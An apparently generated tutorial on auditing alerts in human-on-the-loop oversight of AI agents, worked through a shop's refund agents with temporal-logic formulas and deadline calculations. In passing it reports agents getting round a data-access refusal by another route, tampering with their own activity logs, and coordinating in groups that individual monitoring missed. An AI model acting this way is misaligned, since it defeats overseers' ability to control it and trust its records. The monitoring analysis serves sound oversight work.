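# How to check that human-on-the-loop monitoring of AI systems raises alerts in time

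## Human-on-the-loop oversight and what an audit of its monitoring must show

In human-on-the-loop oversight, an AI system acts on its own while a person monitors it and can step in when something goes wrong. Organisations use it when a system takes too many actions, or takes them too quickly, for anyone to approve each one beforehand. For example, an online shop might let AI agents read customers' messages, look up their orders and issue refunds while an employee on shift monitors all the agents. She can't read every conversation, so she relies on software to alert her when an agent appears to have broken the shop's rules. This arrangement protects the shop only if the alerts come early enough for her to act, and an audit of the monitoring checks whether they do.

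### In the loop, on the loop and fully autonomous

With a human in the loop, the system proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. For example, a shop's refund agent prepares a payment but doesn't send it until someone approves. With a human on the loop, the agent sends the payment without approval, while a person monitors it and can stop the agent or reverse the payment. Operation is fully autonomous when nobody is assigned to watch the system while it runs, or when the person watching cannot stop it. The shop then learns of a mistake from a complaint or from its monthly accounts.

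The idea behind human-on-the-loop oversight is older than the term. Engineers have long studied supervisory control, in which a machine runs by itself and an operator checks it from time to time and adjusts it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for human oversight that draws on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. It treats monitoring and intervention as the two fundamental processes of oversight, citing work that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978).

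The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" are also common in the debate over autonomous weapons, but official US policy uses different ones. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive on such weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, and autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It also defines a subset of autonomous systems as operator-supervised, meaning they are designed to let operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches human-in-the-loop roughly to the semi-autonomous category and human-on-the-loop to the operator-supervised one. Horowitz (2025), who used to run the Pentagon office responsible for the directive,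 points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. Earlier, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the phrase appeared nowhere in the department's policy.

The wording has changed over time. The 2012 edition of the U.S. Department of Defense directive used the term "human-supervised" systems. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon dropped the word "human" before "operator", which changes little, since the glossary defines an operator as a person. The wording may change again. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 requires the Pentagon to update the directive. Crowell & Moring's *National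 Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* gives the deadline as 90 days, with yearly reviews after that. Anyone who uses these definitions for an audit should check which edition is in force.

The clause about damage is the useful part for an auditor because it puts a time limit in the definition. An operator-supervised weapon differs from other autonomous weapons only in that somebody can stop it soon enough. Likewise, if alerts about the refund agents arrive after the money can no longer be recovered, the agents are in effect fully autonomous, even though a person is monitoring them. The 2012 directive allowed supervised weapons for local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which leave little time to ask permission. That speed is the reason for taking the human out of the loop, but it also makes it hard for the human to intervene.

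Labels are a poor guide to the mode of oversight in use. Just Security cites the Altius, a drone that its maker, Anduril, has marketed as having an "operator on the loop". In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final call on whether to engage, which puts the human in the loop. Oversight that looks in-the-loop can also be on-the-loop. If an AI agent's refund waits thirty seconds for a human to click an approval button and then goes out without the click, the human is on the loop. A single fleet of agents can also mix modes, with large refunds waiting for approval while small ones go out immediately, so an auditor has to determine the mode for each type of action.

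### From violation to intervention

Gaube and colleagues model oversight as a loop in which the overseer monitors, assesses the risk, decides, intervenes, and then monitors the result. An audit of alerts needs to break the monitoring step down further, because a good deal of software sits between an agent's mistake and a person hearing of it. The violation must leave evidence, a monitor must read that evidence and raise an alert, and a person must receive the alert and intervene. Any of these steps can fail.

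The process begins with a violation, which is an action, a pattern of actions or a rate of errors that breaks the specification, the written rules on what the AI system may and may not do. Suppose the shop's rules forbid a refund until the warehouse has confirmed the return, and an agent refunds a customer whose parcel never came back. The onset is the moment the agent sends the payment, and every later delay is measured from then. Without a written rule, the employee might still dislike the payment, but there would be no agreed violation to alert her to.

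The violation then has to leave evidence. The shop's payment log shows that money went out, but the record of returned parcels sits in the warehouse's own database. If that database passes its records on only once a night, a bad refund looks the same as a good one until morning. Gaube and colleagues say that hidden, delayed and fragmented cues degrade monitoring, and the evidence of the missing parcel is both delayed and fragmented.

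A monitor reads the evidence and decides whether to raise an alert. It may be a fixed rule, a classifier or another AI model that reviews the agents' work. A rule that compares each refund with the price of the order will catch an agent that refunds too much, but not one that refunds the correct amount for a parcel that was never returned.

If the monitor flags the refund, it must also alert someone. An alert is a message that reaches a named person whose job is to act on it. A log entry doesn't count, and neither does a red tile on a dashboard that nobody is assigned to watch. The usual failure is to send the message to a shared inbox that the team reads only on weekdays. Alert latency is the time from the onset of the problem until the alert reaches the named person. In this case, the message arrives on Sunday but nobody opens it until Monday, so the latency runs until Monday.

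The person must then notice the alert and understand it. A shift worker may well do neither if the alert reads "anomaly, score 0.93", gives no order number, and arrives among forty notices about late parcels.

Even a worker who understands what is happening needs a way to stop it. She may be able to watch the agents while only an off-duty engineer has permission to pause them. Gaube and colleagues list authority, skill and willingness among the conditions for intervening, and add that the intervention must be available and workable at that moment. They warn most strongly against oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it, which creates an illusion of control. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of AI agents, similarly caution against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective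 control.

One system usually needs more than one such chain. In the hospital example of Gaube and colleagues, an AI tool looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist corrects the tool's report on a particular patient, while a clinical safety officer follows trends across many patients and can spot a slow decline that no single scan would reveal. The two chains differ in the evidence used, the person responsible and the remedy. The refund agents likewise need a second chain for wrongly refused refunds, because each refusal may look reasonable by itself and the fault is visible only in the share of refusals over a week. An auditor who has checked only the chain for overpayments knows almost nothing about the chain for refusals.

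### The claim under test

An audit tests the claim that, for each kind of violation, at least a stated share of cases produces an alert within the alert deadline. The alert deadline is the longest alert latency that still leaves the person time to prevent the harm. The claim covers only the delivery of the alert, so the person's response needs a separate test, although the deadline already allows time for that response.

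The words "for each kind" matter because a pooled figure mostly reflects the common violations. Suppose that of 1,000 violations, 900 are trivial overpayments and 100 are refunds to a fraudster's account. A monitoring setup that gives timely alerts for 99% of the overpayments and 10% of the frauds scores about 90% overall, but the shop still loses the money in nine out of ten frauds.

The required share must be written down before the test, because otherwise any result can pass. Zhu and Cai distinguish the delegator, who grants an AI system its objective and authority, from the operator, who monitors it or takes over on the delegator's behalf. The delegator should set the share, since it specifies how many unstopped violations the business will tolerate. In the shop, the delegator is the manager who let the agents pay out money, and the employee on shift shouldn't have to guess the figure.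 The claim must also state the conditions it covers, because an alert that arrives promptly on a quiet Tuesday may sit in a queue during the January sales, or arrive at three in the morning when no one is on duty. The claim therefore includes coverage, the share of violations, workloads and hours for which the monitoring can produce an alert at all.

Monitoring can fail even when its detection rate and average delay, reported separately, both look acceptable. Suppose there are 100 violations of one kind, with an alert deadline of ten minutes. Seventy produce an alert after two minutes, ten produce one after an hour, and twenty produce none. The detection rate is 80%, and the average delay over the detected cases is 9.25 minutes, just inside the deadline. Yet only 70 of the 100 violations produced an alert in time. The detection rate includes the ten alerts that came too late to help prevent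 harm, and the average delay leaves out the twenty violations that produced no alert, because they have no delay to measure.

The average delay can improve even when monitoring gets worse. If the shop switches off whatever produced the ten late alerts, the mean delay drops from 9.25 minutes to two, but the shop learns of fewer violations. An auditor can avoid this problem by giving each violation without an alert an infinite latency and counting how many violations raised an alert within the deadline. Late and missing alerts then both count as failures. The auditor should still list the late alerts separately, since they can help the shop recover money or stop the next violation of the same kind.

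A monitor that raised an alert on every refund would satisfy this claim, so the audit also has to report the number of false alarms. An employee who gets hundreds of them will soon stop reading the alerts.

A typical benchmark for monitors tests only whether the monitor can label finished records correctly. Researchers give it a set of records, some with violations and some without, and count how many it gets right. The evidence is already complete, no alert has to reach anyone, and there is usually no time limit, so the score doesn't show whether alerts would arrive in time. For example, a monitor might catch 95% of violations on such a test. If 80% of violations in the shop leave evidence that reaches the monitor soon enough, the monitor flags 95% of those, and 90% of the flags reach the employee before the deadline, then about 68% of violations lead to a timely alert (0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90).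 That is 27 points below the benchmark score, even though the score accurately measured how well the monitor detects violations.

Zhu and Cai argue that an AI agent should be judged as a configured system, which includes the model, the software around it, the environment it works in and whoever delegates authority to it. A good benchmark paper supports conclusions about performance under its published task and setup, but it typically leaves out factors such as live permissions and changing interfaces. Zhu and Cai also cite work on coding agents in which the interface design materially affected performance even though the underlying model stayed the same. They are writing about agents that do the work, but a monitor depends just as much on its surroundings, and a benchmark can't show that the warehouse data arrives overnight. Benchmarks are still useful in an audit, because if a monitor misses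 half the violations when it has perfect evidence and unlimited time, there is little reason to expect it to do better in the shop.

### Two halves, and who does them

The audit consists of a review of the design and a test of the running system. In the review, the auditor takes each violation in the specification and asks which evidence would show it, which monitor reads that evidence, who receives the alert, how long each step should take and what that person can do. In the test, the auditor makes violations happen, mostly harmless ones planted for the test, and times the alerts. The review comes first because it takes little effort and because some gaps need no test. If no monitor reads the warehouse data, planting a refund for an unreturned parcel will only confirm that gap. But the design shows only the intended delays, so the auditor has to test the running system to discover, for example,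 that the message queue backs up every evening. The test, however, covers only violations that someone thought to plant.

Weapons policy has a similar division. Under the U.S. Department of Defense directive, senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. At the first review, they verify that the design has the capabilities operators need to exercise judgment over the use of force, and that plans for testing exist. At the second, they verify that the system's capabilities, its interfaces and the operators' training "have been demonstrated" to allow that judgment, and that a regime is in place to monitor changes in the environment, the data and the use of the system. However, the directive exempts operator-supervised weapons for certain kinds of local defence, the closest military parallel to the refund fleet, from this senior review.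 Its general requirements for realistic testing still apply to them.

An audit doesn't have to be carried out by an outsider. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting oversight, intended for developers, organisations that deploy AI, auditors, regulators and researchers. When they tried it on a hiring system, writing down the roles and decision thresholds exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. The people who run a system can find such problems themselves, and they know best where its data comes from. The live half of the audit, in which violations are planted, needs more independence. Whoever tuned the monitor knows what it catches and will tend, even in good faith, to plant violations of that sort, so someone else should choose them. An internal audit department can do this if it doesn't report to the team that owns the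 agents. An outside firm or a regulator is more independent but knows the system less well, and needs access to the logs and permission to plant violations.

Outsiders also ask questions that insiders may have stopped asking. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials about ten Pentagon AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the officials did not know whether their projects would have continuous monitoring after deployment, although the department's own guidelines encourage it. The sample was only ten projects out of more than 300, and some were at an early stage and may not have had monitoring plans yet. But for a system already in service, not knowing would be a finding in the paper half of the audit, before any test with planted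 violations.

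## Stating each violation so that a missed or late alert can be recognised

An auditor can call an alert missing only if a written rule required it. A typical specification describes how the agents should behave but doesn't define exactly what counts as a breach or when one begins. The paper review therefore starts by turning the specification into a list of violations. Each entry should be precise enough that two people reading the same logs would find the same cases and give them the same start times.

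### Why nobody can audit a vague rule

Suppose the shop's specification tells agents to "use good judgement with refunds". The auditor finds that an agent refunded 800 euros for a scratched lamp and no alert was raised. The monitoring team replies that 800 euros was a reasonable gesture to a loyal customer, so no alert was needed. Neither side can prove the other wrong. Late alerts are just as hard to identify, because latency is measured from the onset of the violation, and nobody can say exactly when the agent stopped using good judgement.

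Chetan Arora, who works on software systems and cybersecurity at Monash University, told The Indian Express in October 2026 that "a monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against." He expects organisations that deploy agents without clear limits to keep adding dashboards that compare the agents' work with an unwritten sense of good behaviour.

One of Arora's examples is an OpenAI agent asked to summarise public data on medical spending. When it was refused access to the data on the Australian Medicare website by one route, it tried another. Arora argues that the monitoring should have treated this as a red flag. But without a rule about refusals, a second attempt looks like the persistence people want from an agent. A rule such as "after a refusal, an agent must not seek the same data by another route" supplies a condition and an onset, which is the first attempt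 by the new route.

The problem remains when the monitor is an AI model. Arora says such monitors rarely get clear instructions on what to look for. Arora's article also describes a basic monitor from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which one model reviews each action another proposes. METR's list of ways this monitor could fail includes an action that falls outside the monitoring criteria.

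Vague rules are common partly because agents' goals are vague. In *Beyond Component Testing*, a review of 262 papers on validating AI agents, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) give "act helpfully" and "escalate appropriately" as examples of goals that depend on context and play out over time. Classical software testing assumes that requirements can be stated as explicit properties of inputs and outputs. For agents, Mirto and colleagues recommend "bounded-autonomy contracts", which are explicit limits on what the agent may do on its own, and constraints that software checks while the agent runs. An agent can still have the goal of being helpful, but the audit needs these explicit limits as well.

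### The shop's rules and the list of violations

The refund agents work under four rules:

- **R1:** An agent may not issue a refund above 500 euros without approval, and the payment system holds every payout for 30 minutes before the money leaves.
- **R2:** A customer account may receive at most three refunds in 24 hours, counted across all agents.
- **R3:** No customer data leaves the company.
- **R4:** About 1% of refunds break the shop's refund policy, for example because the parcel never came back. The shop accepts this, but someone must notice if the share rises to 5%.

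These rules are much better than "use good judgement", but an auditor can't test them yet. For each violation, the list should state the condition that defines it, when it starts, what evidence would reveal it, how severe it is and who owns it.

The condition defines exactly what counts as a violation. R1 contains two conditions, since a payout that leaves after five minutes breaks the rule even if someone approved it. For R2, the shop counts refunds over a rolling 24 hours, because a count that restarts at midnight can miss violations. If a customer gets refunds at 9:00, 13:00 and 20:00 on Monday and another at 8:00 on Tuesday, the rolling count shows four refunds in 23 hours, while the midnight count shows no violation. R3 is too strict if read literally, because it forbids an agent to give the courier a delivery address. The shop has to list the permitted recipients and the data that each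 may receive, so that any transfer outside that list is a violation.

An alert's latency is measured from the onset of the violation. For a refund without approval, the onset is the moment the agent issues the refund, even though the money leaves later. Suppose the agent issues the refund at 14:00, the money leaves at 14:30 and the alert arrives at 14:35. The latency is 35 minutes, and it is too late to cancel the payment. Measuring from the payout would give a latency of only five minutes and make the alert look timely. An organisation faces the same choice when it replays a past incident, since moving the onset changes the latency it measures.

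The list should name the record that would show each violation and who can change that record. According to Arora, the investigation of the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, found that roughly one in five of the OpenAI agents involved had tried to tamper with their own activity records. The shop should therefore look for R1 violations in the payment system's log, which the agents can't edit, rather than in an agent's account of its own work.

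Severity is most useful when written as a short description of the harm, including whether the shop can undo it. A label such as "high" does little to help the manager decide what share of violations must produce a timely alert. The owner is a named person who settles borderline cases and keeps the entry up to date, and need not be the person who receives the alerts. The employee on shift may get the alert about leaked data, but she shouldn't have to decide at midnight whether a new courier counts as a permitted recipient.

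| Violation | Condition | Onset | Evidence | Severity | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, approval | An agent issues a refund above 500 euros without prior approval | The agent issues the refund | Payment log and approval log | Loss of the refund, unless someone cancels it during the hold | Head of payments |
| R1, hold | A payout leaves less than 30 minutes after an agent issued it | The money leaves | Payment log | Loss of the time to cancel | Head of payments |
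| R2 | One account gets more than three refunds within 24 hours, from any agents | An agent issues the fourth refund | Refund records of all agents, grouped by account | Likely fraud, with losses that grow with each refund | Head of fraud prevention |
| R3 | An agent sends customer data outside the permitted list | The first data leaves the company | Contents and recipients of outgoing messages | Harm to customers that the shop can't undo | Data protection officer |
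| R4 | The share of refunds that break the policy rises from about 1% to 5% | The share reaches 5% | Checks of refunds against the policy, including warehouse records | Small losses that add up | Manager who authorised the agents |

Precisely stated rules can miss harmful actions. Under these rules, agents can pay one account three refunds of 500 euros each in a day without asking anyone. If those refunds were fraudulent, the monitoring was not at fault for raising no alert, and the auditor should report a gap in the specification. Arora also warns about agents that use an authorised tool for an unintended purpose, which a list of permitted tools will not catch. A shop may reasonably keep a general instruction to staff to report anything odd, but it can't count such reports towards the claim under test, because nobody can say how many odd things there were to report.

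### One action, a pattern or a rate

Some violations consist of a single action. An 800-euro refund without approval breaks R1, and sending a customer's address to a stranger breaks R3. A monitor can check each such action separately if it has access to the approval log for R1 and the list of permitted recipients for R3.

R2 is different because each refund may be proper on its own. If four agents each issue one refund to the same account, a monitor that checks each refund or each agent separately will pass all four. Only a count of refunds per account, across all agents, reveals the violation. In Arora's account of the Hugging Face breach, roughly 700 agents ended up working together, none looked suspicious individually, and the danger was visible only at the level of the group. He also expects current monitoring to miss slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic enough to set off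 an alarm.

The entry for a pattern must therefore specify which actions belong together and over what period. R2 groups refunds by customer account, so a customer with two accounts can get six refunds in a day without breaking it. The monitor must also keep its record of those actions for at least the whole period. If the software restarts every night and loses its count, it will miss the four refunds between Monday morning and Tuesday morning.

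R4 concerns a rate. One refund for a parcel that never came back breaks the refund policy, but the shop expects about one such refund in every hundred, so it learns almost nothing about R4 from a single case. It also learns little from a small batch. If refunds go wrong independently, a batch of 20 has about an 18% chance of containing at least one bad refund when the rate is 1%, and about a 36% chance of containing none when the rate is 5%. A monitor needs many refunds to distinguish the two rates, and waiting for them adds further delay.

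The onset of R4 is also the hardest to determine. An agent's error rate might jump after a software update, or rise gradually over weeks as customers learn which excuses work. The list defines the onset as the moment the underlying share reaches 5%, but no log records that moment, so after a real incident the auditor can usually only estimate it. In a test, the auditor knows the onset because she decides when to start adding bad refunds.

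Research offers less help with this kind of problem than with others. Mirto and colleagues found that only 14 of the 262 papers they reviewed dealt mainly with validity over time, which includes drift in an agent's behaviour, compared with 105 on evaluating behaviour. These counts don't measure how good the methods are.

### The alert requirement as a formula

Once the list exists, the requirement for each entry has the same form: whenever the violation occurs, an alert follows within a set time. Computer scientists write this in metric temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events and the time between them:

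G(v → F[0,L] a)

Here v means that the violation begins, and a means that an alert about it reaches the named person. L is the alert deadline. The arrow means "if … then". F ("finally") means that something happens at some later point, and the interval [0,L] requires that point to come no more than L after v. G ("globally") applies the whole requirement at every moment. With a deadline of ten minutes, if an agent breaks R1 at 14:00, the alert must reach the named person by 14:10. The formula is false if the alert arrives at 14:11 or never arrives.

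Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, call a requirement of this type a bounded response property. Their example is a system in which a grant must follow every request within five time units. But the formula's usefulness depends on how the auditor defines v and a, and both are easy to get wrong.

*Bounded Response*, a University of Kaiserslautern catalogue entry on the same pattern, gives the example of a machine that must inform its user within 11 time units of starting to assume that there is a malfunction. That requirement is sensible for passing on a suspicion, but it starts timing too late for an audit. If v meant "the monitor detects a possible violation", a monitor that never detected anything would satisfy the formula. The auditor therefore has to define v as the violation itself, whether or not any software detected it.

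The alert must be about that specific violation. Otherwise, a notice at 14:05 about a late parcel would satisfy the requirement for an alert about the unapproved refund at 14:00. When two violations occur close together, the auditor must also check that the alert covers both.

Taken literally, the formula requires a timely alert for every violation, but the shop claims timely alerts for only a stated share of them. The auditor can use the formula to mark each violation as a pass or a fail, and then calculate the share that passed.

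### Why "eventually" needs a deadline

Whether a log can ever prove a breach depends partly on whether the rule forbids an action or requires one. Alpern and Schneider made this distinction precise in *Defining Liveness* (1985), building on earlier work by Leslie Lamport. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of runs that satisfy it.

A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. If a run breaks it, there is a point in the run after which no continuation can satisfy the property. In symbols, if a run σ is not in the property P, then σ has a finite beginning σᵢ such that σᵢβ is not in P for any continuation β. R1's ban on unapproved refunds above 500 euros is a safety property because, once an agent has issued such a refund, the log up to that moment is enough to establish the breach, whatever the agent does later.

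A liveness property P requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, every finite beginning α has some continuation β such that αβ is in P. Suppose the shop had a rule that every complaint eventually gets an answer. A complaint that has waited 40 days doesn't break the rule, because an agent might answer on day 41. No log, however long, can prove a breach, so no monitor could raise a justified alert about one.

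Many practical rules combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and they give "until" as an example. One such rule is that an agent withholds a refund until the warehouse confirms the return, and that the confirmation must eventually come. The safety part forbids a refund before the confirmation, and a log can show a breach. The liveness part requires the confirmation to come, but a customer could wait forever without the log proving a breach. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986), a follow-up paper, gives a mechanical way to make this split for rules written as a certain type of state machine. An auditor can usually make it by looking for the word "eventually" or a duty with no deadline.

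The remedy is to add a deadline. If agents must answer every complaint within two days, anyone reading the log can identify a breach as soon as two days pass without an answer. Henzinger (1992) observed in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* that a requirement that something good happen within a certain time has many characteristics of safety, although the version without a time limit is a classic liveness property. Setting a deadline rarely changes what people meant. *From Liveness to Promptness* notes that designers tend to read "eventually" as "within some limit" even when they haven't specified the limit.

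No test can refute the claim that every violation eventually produces an alert, because the team can always reply that the alert is still on its way. If the formula includes the time limit L, the auditor can declare an alert missed or late as soon as L has passed.

A deadline is breached when nothing happens, so no event marks the breach. Software that runs only when a new log entry arrives may not detect an unanswered complaint until someone does something else, so a monitor for deadlines needs its own timer.

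### What a monitor can decide

Monitorability concerns which rules a monitor can decide from a record that is still growing. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007) let a monitor give one of three verdicts. It answers "false" if no continuation of the record could satisfy the rule, "true" if every continuation would, and "inconclusive" otherwise. They call a record ugly if no continuation can lead to "true" or "false", at which point the monitor might as well stop. Following Pnueli and Zaks, they call a rule monitorable if it has no ugly records.

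This definition can mislead an auditor. "An agent eventually answers this complaint" is monitorable in this sense because the monitor can report "true" when the reply goes out, but it can never report "false", which is the verdict that would trigger an alert. Published definitions also differ. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) identifies rules that are monitorable under some definitions and not under others. For example, "failure never occurs and eventually success is reached" is monitorable under Pnueli and Zaks's definition but not under several stricter ones. An auditor who reads that a rule is monitorable should ask whether a monitor can detect every breach of it, which Aceto and colleagues call being monitorable for violations.

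The alert formula passes this stricter test. Amara and colleagues show that a monitor can detect every breach of a metric temporal logic formula if each "until" without a time limit lies under an odd number of negations. G ("globally") is shorthand for "not eventually not", and "eventually" is a simple form of "until", so G contains one unlimited "until" under one negation. F[0,L] has a time limit and doesn't count. Without the limit, F would add an unlimited "until" under an even number of negations, so the formula would fail the condition. Amara and colleagues give the version without a limit, "every request is eventually followed by a grant", as their standard example of a rule that is not monitorable.

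These results assume that the monitor can observe the events in the rule. Amara and colleagues state this as a condition for monitoring a system whose inner workings are unknown. If the shop's logs record that an agent sent a message but not what the message contained, the monitor cannot detect a breach of R3, whatever formula it uses.

R4 needs one more step, because no finite set of refunds proves that the underlying rate has risen. With a true rate of 1%, a batch of 100 will still contain five or more bad refunds about once in 300 batches. The shop can set a limit on a count that the monitor can check, such as the number of bad refunds among the last few hundred. Crossing the limit triggers the alert, but the onset is still the moment the underlying rate reached 5%. If the shop measured the delay from when the count crossed the limit, it would leave out the time the bad refunds took to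 accumulate.

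## Deriving the deadline for each alert

The alert formula leaves one quantity open, the alert deadline L. The auditor should work it out from how soon the violation does its damage and how long a person needs to stop it. If a team instead sets L to the delay its software already achieves, nearly every alert will count as on time.

### How much time the alert can take

Two delays have to fit into the time to harm, which runs from the onset to the point where nobody can prevent the damage any more. The alert latency comes first, followed by the response time, from the alert's delivery to a completed intervention. Because neither delay is perfectly predictable, a safety margin has to fit in as well. If A is the alert latency, R the response time, M the margin and H the time to harm, the alert is useful when

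A + R + M ≤ H

The alert deadline L is the largest A that satisfies this:

L = H − R − M

In words, the alert deadline is the time to harm minus the response time minus the safety margin.

For an unapproved refund under R1, H is the 30 minutes for which the payment system holds the payout. The shop also has a pager log, which records when each alert reached the employee on duty and when she decided what to do about it. In 95% of cases she had read the alert and reached a decision within 12 minutes. Cancelling a payout takes one more minute, and the shop sets aside five minutes as a margin. That leaves

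30 − 12 − 1 − 5 = 12 minutes

Suppose an agent issues an unapproved refund at 14:00, and the money will leave at 14:30 unless the refund is cancelled. The alert must reach the employee by 14:12 so that she can decide by 14:24 and the cancellation can go through by 14:25.

The margin is for problems such as a slow login or a one-minute difference between two systems' clocks, not for late alerts. An alert that arrives at 14:15 is late even if the employee is quick that day and cancels the payout with ten minutes to spare. If the team used the margin to excuse late alerts, nothing would be left for the other problems.

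The 12-minute deadline for the unapproved refund also depends on the 30-minute hold on payouts. If a payout leaves after five minutes, that is a separate violation of R1, and an alert about the refund can meet its deadline but still arrive after the money has gone. The auditor should check in the payment log that payouts wait 30 minutes, rather than rely on the policy document.

The alert for a fourth refund to one account, which breaks R2, may need a deadline shorter than 12 minutes, even though the refund is in the same 30-minute hold. The employee has to look at four refunds, perhaps from four different agents, before she can tell a fraud from a customer who returned four parcels. If the pager log contains mostly single refunds, an estimate based on it will be too low for the time she needs here.

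### The same subtraction in engineering

Safety engineers do this calculation under other names. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, uses the fault tolerant time interval, which is the time from when a fault occurs to when a hazardous event could follow if no safety mechanism acts. The standard divides the handling of the fault into a detection interval and a reaction interval, which together must fit inside the fault tolerant time interval. Suppose a steering fault could push a car out of its lane after 200 milliseconds, and the electronics need 120 milliseconds to bring the steering into a safe state. Detection can then take at most 80 milliseconds, minus any safety margin.

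IEC 61511, which covers safety systems in chemical plants and other process industries, has a similar quantity called process safety time. This is the time from a failure in the process or its basic controls to the hazardous event that would follow if the safety system did nothing. Process engineers commonly use a rule of thumb that the safety system should take no more than half of this time. The rule would allow R1 15 minutes in total, and the response takes 13, so two would remain for the alert. The shop's five-minute margin is much less cautious. That may be reasonable for a refund, but the manager who authorised the agents should choose it knowingly.

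In both of those standards the reaction usually comes from a machine. The alarm management standards, ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart IEC 62682, deal with a human operator in a control room and are closer to the shop's situation. They define an allowable response time, which is the longest the operator can take to act after the alarm and still avoid the consequence. It starts at the alarm, so it is the time left after the alert latency. An R1 alert that arrives exactly on its deadline leaves 18 minutes, 13 for the employee's response and five for the margin. An auditor can also subtract the latency that the monitoring actually achieves from the time to harm and ask whether anyone could respond in the remaining time. AI teams often miss another principle of alarm management, that a notice shouldn't be an alarm if the operator has no time to respond to it. The plant then needs some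 other protection.

### Slow responses and fast harms

The shop used the 95th percentile of response times, the time within which 95% of responses were complete, rather than the average. Suppose the pager log holds 100 alerts. The employee decided on 80 in three minutes, 16 in 12 minutes and four in 30 minutes, because she was dealing with something else. The average is about 5.5 minutes and the 95th percentile is 12 minutes.

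With the average, the alert deadline would be 18.5 minutes (30 − 5.5 − 1 − 5). An alert that arrived then would leave 11.5 minutes before the payout, and cancelling takes one of them. Anyone who needed 12 minutes or more to decide would be too late, so the shop would lose the money in 20 cases out of 100. With the 95th percentile, the deadline is 12 minutes. The employee then has up to 17 minutes to decide if she uses the whole margin, and only the four slowest responses fail. The average is misleading here because the 80 quick responses pull it down, though a quick response to one refund leaves no extra time for another.

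Which percentile of response time to use depends on the share of violations the shop wants to stop. If the manager wants 99% of unapproved refunds cancelled, the 95th percentile isn't enough, because 5% of responses take longer. But estimating a high percentile requires many recorded responses. With only 20, there is about a 36% chance that none is slower than the true 95th percentile, and the shop would then set its deadline too late.

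Pager logs can give misleading response times in other ways. Many record when someone pressed "acknowledge", which a half-asleep person can do in ten seconds without reading the message. Alerts that nobody answered may be missing from the log, even though they should count as the slowest responses. If responses are slower at night, a single percentile for the whole week will underestimate night response times. Timing the whole response, from delivery to cancellation, is better than adding up separate percentiles for each step, because the sum is generally not the percentile of the total.

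The shop can also cap the response time. If nobody has decided within 12 minutes, the payment system could automatically extend the hold or cancel the payout, and the four slow responses would no longer cost any money. But this would delay some legitimate refunds whenever the employee was busy.

To be cautious, the shop should take people's response time from the long end of its distribution and the time to harm from the short end.

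### When no alert can be early enough

R3 protects customer data. Once an agent has sent a customer's address to a stranger, the shop can't get it back, so the time to harm is practically zero. With the response time and margin from R1, the formula gives

0 − 13 − 5 = −18 minutes

The alert would have to arrive 18 minutes before the violation. A faster monitor wouldn't help, because even an instant alert would reach the employee after the message had been sent.

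A negative deadline means the shop has to prevent the action instead of reporting it. The outgoing mail system can compare each recipient with the permitted list and block any message that doesn't match. If the list isn't enough to decide, the system can hold the message, which creates a time to harm where there was none. If a monitor needs two minutes to flag a held message, the hold has to last at least 20 minutes to leave time for the response and the margin. Holding every message for 20 minutes would annoy customers waiting for an answer, so the shop would hold only the doubtful ones. It could also hold those until someone approves them, which puts a human in the loop for that type of action.

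An alert about a leak is still useful because an agent that has sent out one address may be about to send a thousand. The shop can set a separate deadline for stopping the rest, based on how fast an agent could send them. But such alerts can't prevent the first disclosure, so the audit report should list R3 as a rule that needs a block or a hold. The auditor then has to test the block itself, because a filter that fails open on a busy evening leaves R3 unprotected.

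### Estimating an unknown time to harm

For R1, the time to harm is a setting in the payment system, but most violations don't come with such a number. For those, the auditor can start by identifying the step after which nobody can undo the damage, such as money leaving an account, a stranger opening a file, or a supplier starting to make goods that an agent ordered by mistake. The auditor then estimates how soon after the onset that step could happen, and there is usually some evidence for this.

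Past incidents can show how soon harm occurs. Suppose the shop starts paying some refunds as gift cards, which don't go through the 30-minute hold. The harm occurs when a fraudster spends the card. Records of earlier frauds show that half the cards were still unspent after a day, but the fastest 5% were emptied within ten minutes. If the shop used the median, it would allow almost 24 hours for the alert, and half the cards would already be spent by then. If it used the ten-minute figure, subtracting 18 minutes for response and margin would again give a negative deadline, so the shop should hold the gift cards too. Past records can still mislead, because fraudsters who learn about a delay will try to beat it.

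If there are no past incidents to learn from, a team can act out the violation in a copy of the system, with fake money and fake customers, and time it. The testers should try to be fast, and should be allowed to use an AI agent if one could cause the harm in reality. A team can also use a simulation, but should run it under varied conditions because the deadline depends on the shortest plausible time.

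Damage that builds up gradually needs a different approach, because there is no single step after which it is irreversible. R4 tolerates 1% of refunds that break the policy and treats 5% as a violation. The additional loss per day is then 0.04 × n × v, where n is the number of refunds per day and v their average value. If the manager is willing to lose at most B euros before someone steps in, the time to harm is

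H = B / (0.04 × n × v)

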